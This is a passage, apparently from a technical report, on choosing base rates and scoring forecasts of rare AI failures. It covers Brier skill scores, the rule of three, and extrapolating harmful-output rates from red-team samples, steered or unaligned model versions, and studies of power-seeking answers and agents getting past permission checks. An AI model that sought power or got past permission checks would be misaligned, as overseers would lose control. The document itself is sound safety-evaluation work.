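Estimating a prior from related data in this way is called empirical Bayes. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses it to predict whether an AI system will succeed at a task when only a few results are available. The prior mean comes from millions of public evaluation responses, but c is fixed at 2, so a handful of new results outweighs all of them.

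The choice of c decides the verdict on the four-quarter forecaster:

| How much the similar companies' record counts for | Base rate | BSS if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 7.4% | 0.55 |
| 12 quarters, the same as the company's own record | 5.2% | 0.06 |
| 75 quarters, the same as pooling all the data | 2.9% | −2.03 |

The sign changes at about 13 quarters. After a quiet year, the forecaster scores worse than the base rate if other companies' experience is treated as worth more than 13 quarters of this company's own, and better if it is treated as worth less. If many companies had long records, the evaluator could estimate c from how much their rates differ, since similar rates would justify a large c and widely scattered rates a small one. The other companies have had only one incident among them, so the evaluator can't estimate c this way and should choose it by judgement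 and state it in the registration.

A fixed c of 2 has almost no effect on estimates for very rare failures. If the broad class has a rate of 10 per 100,000, the prior adds only 0.0002 failures to the 2 observed in 50,000 responses. For the prior to add one full failure, c would have to be 10,000. The combined estimate would then be 3 failures in 60,000, or 5 per 100,000.

If an evaluator thinks one of several classes is the right one but doesn't know which, the right base rate for a single case is the ordinary weighted average of their rates, because only the mean matters, as explained earlier. Averaging on a logarithmic scale gives a lower answer, though it can seem natural when rates differ by factors of ten. For two equally plausible rates of 1 and 100 per 100,000, the ordinary average is 50.5 and the logarithmic one is 10. A developer who used 10 would expect about a fifth of the failures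 that the two rates imply on average. Murphy's combination of the long-run rate with the most recent one is also a weighted average of two reference classes.

The evaluator can then update the weights after each outcome, in proportion to how probable that outcome was under each class. If the weights start equal, a year with no incidents raises the weight on the similar companies' record from 50% to 59%, and a year with one incident lowers it to 21%. The evaluator should apply the new weights only to later forecasts, because using them to score the year that produced them would give the baseline hindsight.

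### Taking the base rate from the scored cases

Many evaluators avoid choosing a reference class by using the failure rate among the cases they are scoring. This makes the Brier skill score improper in small samples and gives the baseline an unfair advantage whose size is easy to calculate.

Suppose n independent cases each fail with probability q, and a share ȳ of them do. The in-sample baseline states ȳ for every case, and its Brier score is ȳ(1 − ȳ). On average ȳ equals q, but the average of ȳ² is q² + q(1 − q)/n, because ȳ varies from sample to sample. Subtracting gives the expected score,

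q(1 − q)(1 − 1/n).

This is better than the q(1 − q) of a forecaster who knows the true rate exactly. A baseline that uses the observed rate from N earlier cases pays for its uncertainty instead of profiting from it. Its expected score is q(1 − q) plus the variance of the estimate, q(1 − q)/N, or

q(1 − q)(1 + 1/N).

These corrections hardly matter when both the earlier and the scored periods contain thousands of independent cases. With 12 earlier quarters and 4 scored ones, a forecaster who repeats the rate observed in the earlier quarters has an expected Brier score of 1.083 q(1 − q), while the in-sample baseline's is 0.75 q(1 − q). The forecaster's expected score is 44% worse, even though nobody could have known more about the base rate beforehand.

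No constant forecast can beat the in-sample baseline, because ȳ is the constant with the lowest Brier score for those outcomes. Suppose the four-quarter forecaster's 5% is exactly right. In the 81% of years with no incidents, the baseline's Brier score is zero and the BSS is undefined. In every other year the BSS is negative (−0.21 with one incident, for example), so the forecaster never gets credit for having the right rate.

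Multiplying the in-sample baseline's score by n/(n − 1) makes it correct on average, but the score is still zero when nothing fails. Giving each case the failure rate of all the other cases doesn't help either. If one of four quarters has an incident, that quarter gets a baseline of 0% and the others get 33%, so the baseline assigns the lowest probability to the quarter that had the incident. It scores 0.33, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

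The correction depends on the number of *independent* cases, which can be far smaller than the total. *Radar Maxima* (Hess, 2025) scores German forecasts of heavy rain in 2024 against the base rate of those same cases, although 13 years of earlier data were available. The forecasts cover 399 weather stations over a year, so 1/n is tiny if every case is independent. But each forecast concerns a circle with a radius of 40 km, which contains 5.1 stations on average, so one storm can count as several cases. On AlignmentForecastBench, where 426 cases come from 27 fine-tuned models, the in-sample advantage is between 1/426 (0.2%) and roughly 1/27 (4%).

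In-sample base rates are still useful for diagnosis, because the formula that splits the BSS into resolution and calibration error uses them. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (Ben Bouallègue, 2015), a study of solar radiation forecasts, uses the split to measure how much skill recalibration could recover, which is the calibration error divided by the outcome variance. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives approximate sampling variances for each part. The in-sample rate can therefore show why a forecast scored badly, but a rate fixed beforehand should be used to judge whether the forecast beat the base rate.

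Simon Mason questioned the use of climatology as the baseline in *On Using "Climatology" as a Reference Strategy* (2004). Jolliffe and Stephenson summarise his objection as being that both unskilful forecasts and forecasts with real skill can score below zero against it. Mason therefore proposed a reference that depends on the forecasts under assessment, chosen so that unskilful forecasts don't score below zero on average. His objection is reasonable when the base rate is uncertain, because a forecaster who honestly estimates it from 12 quarters will usually miss the true rate and be penalised. But Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that a positive score no longer shows skill under Mason's remedy. They also point out that, contrary to Mason's claim, the BSS is not proper when the base rate comes from the scored sample.

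*Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) derives an exact formula for the sampling variance of the Brier score, which is unbiased. The BSS against climatology is biased, and the paper gives only approximations of its bias and variance. *Appendix D Confidence Intervals* in the manual for METplus, a weather-verification package, reproduces the Brier score formula, which amounts to the variance of the squared errors divided by the number of forecasts. For the forecaster who flagged 20 of 1,000 runs, it gives a standard error of 0.0023 on a score of 0.0082. That forecaster beat the base rate by only 0.0017, but chance moves the forecaster's score and the base rate's score in the same direction, so the difference is less uncertain than either score.

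In simulations, Bradley and colleagues found that it takes a few hundred forecasts and outcomes to establish skill at forecasting infrequent events. AI failures are often too rare for a few hundred cases to be enough. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 300 cases contains no failures 74% of the time.

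## When the old base rate may not apply, or no failure has been seen

The beta estimates in the previous section assume that future cases will fail at the same rate as past ones, and that there are at least a few past failures to count. The first assumption often doesn't hold for AI systems, because developers update models and people change how they use them. When the rate has changed, an evaluator needs recent data and a wider range of plausible rates. The second assumption doesn't hold for the most feared failures, because nobody has seen one yet, so the evaluator needs evidence from other sources.

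### How a stale baseline creates skill

Suppose a coding agent failed in 20% of its runs for ten months, until an update cut the rate to 5%. Two months later, an evaluator scores forecasts for 1,000 new runs, of which 50 fail. Two forecasters who can't tell risky runs from safe ones each use one probability for all the runs. One has seen a recent figure and says 6%, and the other says 0%.

| Baseline | Rate it states | BSS of "6% for every run" | BSS of "0% for every run" |
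|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before the update | 20% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| All twelve months, weighted equally | 17.5% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| All twelve months, with the weight halved for each month of age | 8.7% | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Last month only | 5% | −0.002 | −0.05 |

A forecaster who always predicts a 0% chance of failure gets a Brier skill score of 0.29 against the old rate, higher than the best forecaster on AlignmentForecastBench scored against the pooled rate. Any constant forecast between 0% and 20% would look skilled, because the old rate is 15 percentage points too high.

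For rarer failures, the effect of an outdated base rate is hard to see in the Brier score but large in the total log score. Suppose the rate fell from 20 to 5 per 100,000, and graders then count 35 failures in 700,000 responses. The old rate predicts 140. A forecaster who predicted 42 beats that baseline by 56 on the total log score, which means the forecast made the observed count about 10²⁴ times as probable. Nearly all of that margin comes from the baseline's error.

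Before scoring any forecasters, an evaluator can test whether the proposed baseline is out of date by checking whether it predicted the most recent month about as well as earlier months.

### Discounting old data and widening the prior

The third row of the table uses discounting. The evaluator multiplies each month's failures and successes by a weight that shrinks with age, then adds them to the prior as usual. If each month's weight is d times the next month's, a long record counts as much as 1/(1 − d) months of current data. That is 2 months when d is 0.5, and 10 when d is 0.9.

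Discounting therefore makes the estimate less stale but noisier. If a system fails about twice a month, a d of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 4 failures, and the estimated rate has a standard deviation of about 47% of its mean. A d of 0.9 reduces this to 22%, but the estimate responds to changes much more slowly. An evaluator can reasonably choose the d that would have best forecast each past month from the months before it, and then register that value. If the evaluator knows exactly when the system changed, dropping all earlier data may work better than any discount.

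An evaluator who suspects a change but has no data on it yet can widen the prior. Multiplying both parameters of a beta distribution by the same number below 1 leaves the mean almost unchanged and widens the range of plausible rates. The record of 2 failures in 50,000 responses gave Beta(2.5, 49,998.5). Multiplying both parameters by 0.4 gives roughly Beta(1, 20,000), whose mean is still 5 per 100,000. But the chance of 15 or more failures in the next 100,000 responses rises from 1 in 39 to 1 in 15.

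Forecasters can use past changes in failure rates to decide how much to widen the baseline distribution. OpenAI's failure rates drifted even within a single release, and using GPT-5.2's rates to forecast GPT-5.4's was off by a factor of 1.5 in the median category. If such changes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 60%, close to that of a beta distribution with a = 3, relative to its mean. A forecaster could then build the next model's baseline as if the old record contained about three failures, even if graders had found thousands. One release is weak evidence for that number, and a developer with a longer history could estimate it better.

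### Failures per unit of use

A baseline for a growing technology should track failures per unit of use instead of raw counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance paper discussed earlier, attempts this for generative AI. Its incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage index averages users, messages, the volume of text processed by models, and business spending on model access. Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

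Such a fall would make an old rate far too high. Someone who assumed that the 2023 rate per unit of use would hold, and who predicted the growth in usage exactly, would have forecast a 19-fold rise in incidents. A forecast of a tenfold rise would have beaten that baseline while still overstating the true rise by a factor of 2.7.

The paper warns against reading the ratio as an actual failure rate. The ratio has only three annual data points, and several series lack figures for 2023. The incident index mixes harms that happened, misuse that companies blocked, and allegations in court, and the paper calls it the weaker of the two indices. The decline remains when any one data series is removed, with the 2025 ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. But the paper also suggests that under-reporting of incidents is growing, which would exaggerate the decline.

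The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%. Better detection may have inflated the count of actions. The evidence supports treating 2023's rate per unit of use as too high, but it doesn't give a replacement rate.

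### No failures yet: the rule of three

If failures are independent and happen at rate q, the chance that N cases contain none is (1 − q)^N. A clean record can't rule out a small q, but it makes a large one implausible. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^N = 0.05, so N ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so q ≈ 3/N. This is the rule of three, which comes from medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a version that works at any confidence level. Replacing the 3 with 2.3 gives a 90% limit, and replacing it with 4.6 gives a 99% limit.

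*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to published collections of harmful prompts. A model that produces no harmful output on 520 prompts could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%. For the largest collection it reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, the limit after a clean result is 0.14%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a model would still produce no harmful output on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a widely used collection, 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

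The limit applies only to cases like the ones tested, and it assumes that the grader would have caught any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. If the grader catches a fraction s of failures, the limit becomes 3/(sN). With a grader that catches one failure in five, finding no failures in 2,100 prompts gives a limit of 0.71% instead of 0.14%.

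The limit also depends on the number of failure types. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) points out that evaluators often watch for many possible failures at once and need a limit that holds for all of them. A simple but cautious method is to divide the 5% equally among the types. For 20 unseen types, this replaces the 3 with ln(20/0.05), or about 6.

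An upper limit on a failure rate makes a poor baseline because it is too easy to beat. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that their trials never observed, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. An inflated base rate would also make a careless AI forecaster look skilled. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and the evaluator adopts the rule's upper limit of 3/1,000 as the base rate. The baseline then predicts 30 failures in 10,000 uses, but only one occurs. A forecaster who predicted 10 was ten times too high, yet still beats the baseline by about 19 on the log score.

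The alternative is to put the clean record into a beta distribution, but then the prior decides the answer. With no failures in N cases, the estimated rate is about a/N, where a is the prior's first parameter. Here are four priors after 10,000 clean responses:

| Prior | Estimated failures per million | Chance of no failure in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 100 | 1% |
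| Beta(½, ½), the Jeffreys prior | 50 | 10% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 10 | 63% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1 | 95% |

All four rows use the same data. Suppose a forecaster expects one failure in the next million responses and none occurs. The forecast probability of that outcome was 37%, which is 3.7 times the Jeffreys baseline's probability and well under half of the last row's. Whether the forecaster showed skill therefore depends entirely on the choice of baseline, which the evaluator can't make from the record. The evaluator can instead borrow a rate from a broader reference class or measure how close the model comes to failing.

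### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model's response to the same query varies from one attempt to the next, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to forecast failures that a test never produced. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries and measure each one's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
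2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A riskier query has a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the share.
5. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

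The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, which predicts it for many kinds of distribution. An invented example shows how quickly risk can climb along it:

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.9 | 1 in 800 |
| 1 in 10,000 (extrapolated) | −1.2 | 3.6% |
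| 1 in 100,000 (extrapolated) | −0.5 | 19% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, none would have been likely to produce a harmful answer on a single try, but the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about a fifth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, which they could read directly from the model. They also forecast the share of queries above a given elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets one answer.

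The error measure is the average gap between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the top ten, and uses that curve to estimate the extremes.

| What they forecast | Error of the tail fit | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
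| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit clearly beats the baseline, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A few very bad misses raise that average, since 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and this difference matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

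In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under many system prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But where no prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The reduction in error relative to the baseline was therefore only 22% in these cases, down from 58% overall, and these are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast. Another useful baseline would be to use the highest probability seen in the evaluation as the forecast.

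The largest extrapolations in these tests covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation, and both sets of queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users send different kinds of queries from those in the test set.

### When the tail fit fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method's errors arise when the line doesn't stay straight as far as the deployment scale, or when the evaluation set lacks the riskiest kinds of query. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the other prompts gives no information about them.

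Random variation in the top ten scores usually has the opposite effect, making the forecast too high. The highest score tends to come from a rarer kind of query than its rank suggests, so the fitted scores rise too fast. This is consistent with the earlier study, where forecasts were mostly too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat and forecast the highest probability, across a larger set of such prompts, that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. The larger set was only about eight times the size of the smaller one, so extrapolating over a short range doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

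Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits its behavior. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, the median improvement for the model in the example was 3.3-fold. But the training needs examples of the risky inputs, so it offers little protection against kinds of input nobody has thought of.

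### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by making the failure common, then correcting for the change. The evaluator builds an unsafe version of the model, collects its responses, and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If 300 of 1,000 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 3,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate is 0.3/3,000, or 1 in 10,000.

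Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe versions of models by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They tested five small open-weight models on the StrongREJECT prompts, and their estimates matched direct counts from 10,000 responses per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They left out every prompt with a direct count of zero, so the comparison tests the method only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000.

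In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the prompts when each was tried once, and to 74% at least once when each was tried 10,000 times. Harmless-looking rewording could also greatly change the rate for a single prompt. For one question about demeaning people because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but one of 25 paraphrases raised it to 1 in 700. A base rate from a fixed list of prompts may therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude for people who phrase their requests differently.

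Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to predict the riskiest prompts in a larger set, and their predictions were close. But both sets contained paraphrases of the same 309 questions, so the test was much easier than making predictions for new users would be.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with a rate of 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version produces the first kind often and the second only once in 100,000 responses. In 99% of samples of 1,000, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is half the true rate. In the other 1%, one such response appears, and its weight of 10 pushes the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The method is right on average, but a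 developer who runs it once will usually get an estimate that is too low.

### Extrapolating between two models

A developer often already has a less safe version of a model, such as the one from before safety training. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the word-by-word predictions of the safe and less safe versions in varying proportions. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at proportions where compliance is common, and find that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the safe model. Extending the line gives an estimate of the safe model's rate.

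They tested this method on Qwen 3 4B, paired with a version that no longer tended to refuse. Using prompts on which the safe model had not complied in 100 tries, they predicted which ones would get it to comply at least once in 100,000. The method ranked the prompts as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling. Because the test used AUROC, it shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate.

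Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, check the rates directly. One of their models is a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training to compare secret passwords without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Both this model and the original typically make no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, so tests this small can't show whether the training helped.

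ALE measures how the training changed the model's predictions, then reverses that change and continues past the original model until failures are common. At the chosen setting, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed, a rate of about 12%. The probabilities of the words in those failures show how fast the rate changes with the setting, so a single batch gives both a point on the line and its slope.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly, and some of those rates were as low as about 1 in 100,000. The line bends when failures become very common, because no rate can exceed 100%, and a batch from that region gives a bad slope. Importance sampling on the same batch was more accurate for short answers that could fail in only one way. For longer programs with several kinds of error, it was sometimes far off, as expected from under-coverage.

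These results suggest how much confidence to place in an extrapolated rate when using it as a baseline. If 90% of estimates fall within a factor of three, the standard deviation of the error in the natural log of the rate is roughly two thirds, about the same as for a rate based on two observed failures. An evaluator could therefore centre a beta distribution on the extrapolated rate, with the parameter *a* set to about 2.5. This is well justified only where the evaluator has access to both models and the prompts resemble real use.

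### Misuse with no record

Sampling a model can't show how many criminals will try to use it, or how much damage they will do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a baseline from scenarios. It describes nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimates four quantities for each: the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives an expected annual loss.

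Forecasters can estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking the attack into steps that must all work and multiplying the chances of each step. Small disagreements about the steps therefore become larger disagreements about the total. If 200 groups each launch five attacks a year, and an attack has five steps with a 50% chance each, about 31 attacks succeed each year. At 60% per step, about 78 succeed.

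The baseline describes a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Murray and colleagues take its numbers from incident reports and case studies, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. One cybersecurity expert reviews each scenario. They then estimate how the numbers change for attackers with AI systems that reach given scores on hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, nine experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios. A simulation repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its estimated range and multiplies the values to produce a range of possible losses.

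The modeled risk is higher with the AI systems of 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, partly because Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts usually predicted smaller increases than the human experts did. Murray's team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

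Because attackers now have capable AI, nobody can observe the baseline world or check the estimate for it against future events. A forecaster of actual attacks needs a baseline for the present world. That baseline can be built from the same four quantities, and an evaluator can score forecasts of some of them, such as the number of attacks that security companies record in a year or the share that get past a given step.

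### Scoring forecasts of an event that may never happen

A forecast that a catastrophic failure has a one-in-a-million chance may never produce an outcome to score, but the forecaster can also commit to probabilities for milder versions of it. Here is an invented example for an AI agent:

| Event | Forecast rate per run | Expected in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts without permission | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
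| The unauthorised act can't be undone | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| The irreversible act costs over $1 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

The 100,000 runs will test the first forecast well and the second only weakly. The last forecast depends on a claim that 1 in 50 irreversible acts is very damaging, which the runs can't check. The evaluator should publish a separate score for each level, as with any mixture of common and rare failures.

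*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of ladder to estimate probabilities. A program sends a model a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates new prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues applied this to excessively long or repetitive responses in 12 models, using as few as 200 responses. Because the prompts come from an artificial distribution, they say the results are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. The results are better suited to comparing models.

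A mild failure is useful evidence about a severe one only if both have the same causes. An agent that often deletes the wrong file through carelessness may never try to copy itself to another computer, so a good forecast of the first failure is little evidence about the second.

Forecasting precursors, the events that have to happen on the way to the harm, avoids some of this difficulty. If an agent can cause a disaster only by getting past a permission check, a forecaster can predict how often agents will try to get past it and what share of attempts will succeed, and test runs can supply outcomes for both. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a sign of how close a model is to producing a harmful response. Forecasts of that figure could be scored every week, even if no harmful response ever appeared.

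Evaluators can also build a track record for the forecasting method on failures common enough to count. They give the method a small sample, hide a much larger one, and compare the estimate with the true rate. The baseline should get the same small sample. If 1,000 attempts contain no failures and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the Jeffreys estimate is 50 times too high. An extrapolation within a factor of three of the true rate shows skill, though it is far from exact.

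Such a record supports the method only near the rates at which it was tested. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* used 8 million generations to study outputs that it estimates would occur once in a hundred trillion samples. No one can count failures that rare, and a method's success at 1 in 100,000 is weak evidence that it works at a rate a billion times lower.

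## Testing whether the skill is real, and reporting it

A forecaster can beat any baseline by luck. A large sample does little to rule this out if it contains few failures, because the successes carry almost no information about a rare failure.

### How many failures are needed

The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave the outcomes divided by the probability the other gave them. With natural logarithms, the difference is measured in nats. A lead of 3 nats is a likelihood ratio of e³, or about 20 to 1, which is a reasonable threshold for strong evidence.

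Suppose the baseline expects m failures and the true rate is r times the baseline's. A forecaster who states the true rate gains, on average,

m (r ln r − r + 1) nats.

The number of cases matters only because it helps determine m. If the true rate is twice the baseline rate, the bracket equals 2 ln 2 − 1, or 0.386. Gaining 3 nats then requires an m of 3/0.386, or about 8 failures expected at the baseline rate and about 16 actual failures. That takes about 780,000 cases if the baseline is 1 failure per 100,000 cases, but about 780 if it is 1%.

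| True rate divided by the baseline's | Gain per failure the baseline expects | Expected failures needed for 3 nats | Actual failures, on average | Cases needed at 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 million |
| 1.5 | 0.108 | 28 | 42 | 2.8 million |
| 2 | 0.386 | 8 | 16 | 780,000 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 2.3 | 7 | 230,000 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 0.2 | 2 | 21,000 |

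The first row restates the rule of three. By this measure, the roughly 700,000 responses that OpenAI graded for GPT-5.4 were slightly too few to show convincingly that a failure's rate had doubled from 1 per 100,000.

These figures are averages. If the baseline predicts 8 failures and the true rate is double the base rate, a forecaster who is exactly right gains at least 3 nats only about half the time, and loses to the baseline about 13% of the time. Raising the chance of a 3-nat gain to 80% takes about twice as many cases.

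The calculation also assumes the baseline is a single known rate. Suppose that rate is estimated from 8 failures in an earlier record as long as the scored period, and 16 failures then occur, as the forecaster predicted. The likelihood ratio in the forecaster's favor is 22 to 1 against a fixed expectation of 8, but only 5.5 to 1 against the predictive distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the earlier rate.

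A forecaster who can pick out risky cases needs fewer failures to show skill. In the invented example of 1,000 agent runs, one forecaster gave 20 runs a 30% chance of failing, and 6 of the 10 failures were among them. The forecaster gained ln 30, or 3.4 nats, on each of those 6 over a baseline forecast of 1%. After losses on other runs, the forecaster led the baseline by 17.8 nats.

### Comparing two forecasts on the same cases

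That forecaster's Brier score beat the base rate's by 0.0017. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0039, more than twice the lead. But both forecasters faced the same runs, so the same failures raised both scores. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference in squared error run by run:

| Runs | Number | Base rate's squared error minus the forecaster's |
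|---|---|---|
| Flagged, failed | 6 | 0.4901 |
| Flagged, succeeded | 14 | −0.0899 |
| Not flagged, failed | 4 | −0.0119 |
| Not flagged, succeeded | 976 | 0.0001 |

The differences have a mean of 0.0017 and a standard deviation of 0.039. Dividing the standard deviation by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.0012, a third of the unpaired standard error. Dividing the mean and standard error by the base rate's expected score of 0.0099 gives a BSS of 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.42.

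The interval can include zero even though the forecaster leads by 17.8 nats. That lead is strong evidence that a flat 1% is wrong for these runs, but the interval concerns how the forecaster would do in another sample, which depends on whether 30% is roughly right. Stating 30% beats stating 1% only if the flagged runs really fail more than 15.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two. Six failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. There is little doubt that the forecaster can recognise risky runs, but its 30% may be poorly calibrated.

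A p-value only measures evidence that the forecaster can recognise risky runs. The usual permutation test shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times and counts how often the forecasts do as well by chance. Twenty runs picked at random would include 6 or more of the 10 failures about 6 times in a billion. But the forecaster who said 60% for the same runs gets the same p-value, despite a BSS of −0.01. In a 2008 review of verification statistics, Mason prefers confidence intervals because a p-value shows how confident one can be that there is some skill, but not how much. Using slightly simplified numbers, Mason puts the chance of Finley's tornado hits arising by luck at about 10⁻³², yet those warnings, read as certainties, scored far worse than the base rate.

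### The sign-flip test

The exact sign-flip test that OpenAI used for GPT-5.4 works on groups of cases, such as failure types or customers. Suppose a forecaster's leads over the baseline in five groups are 2.1, 1.5, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.3 nats, which total 4.7. Only two of the 32 possible sign combinations give a total of 4.7 or more, the observed one and the one with all five leads positive, so the one-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

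With n groups, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. Four groups can never reach 0.05, even if the forecaster wins all four.

The test also assumes that gains and losses of the same size are equally likely, which is false when most groups contain no failures. Suppose each of six groups has 0.1 expected failures, and the baseline gives the true rate while a forecaster gives half of it. The forecaster beats the baseline by 0.05 nats in every group without a failure. No group has a failure 55% of the time, and the test then gives p = 1/64, or 0.016, in favour of the worse forecaster. The total lead is only 0.3 nats, a ratio of 1.35 to 1, so checking the size of the lead in nats exposes the error.

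### Intervals from three or four failures

Evaluators often get their intervals from the bootstrap. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores* gives the steps:

1. From N pairs of forecast and outcome, draw N at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Compute the score for this resample.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results and report the middle 95%.

For a comparison, the evaluator computes the difference between two forecasters in each resample and checks whether the interval excludes zero.

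The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the whole population, but three or four failures poorly represent all the failures that could happen. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on loan defaults, points out that three events can produce only 10 different resamples and four events only 35. According to the paper, bootstrap intervals for AUROC are likely to become less reliable with six events or fewer.

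If a forecaster flagged all three failures in a sample, every resample that contains a failure shows 100% of failures flagged, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. An exact binomial interval runs from 29% to 100%.

The bootstrap can also set the upper limit on a failure rate too low. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Here are four 95% intervals for that rate of 1.2%:

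| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Wald (the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) | 0.03% to 2.4% |
| Bootstrap | 0.3% to 2.4% |
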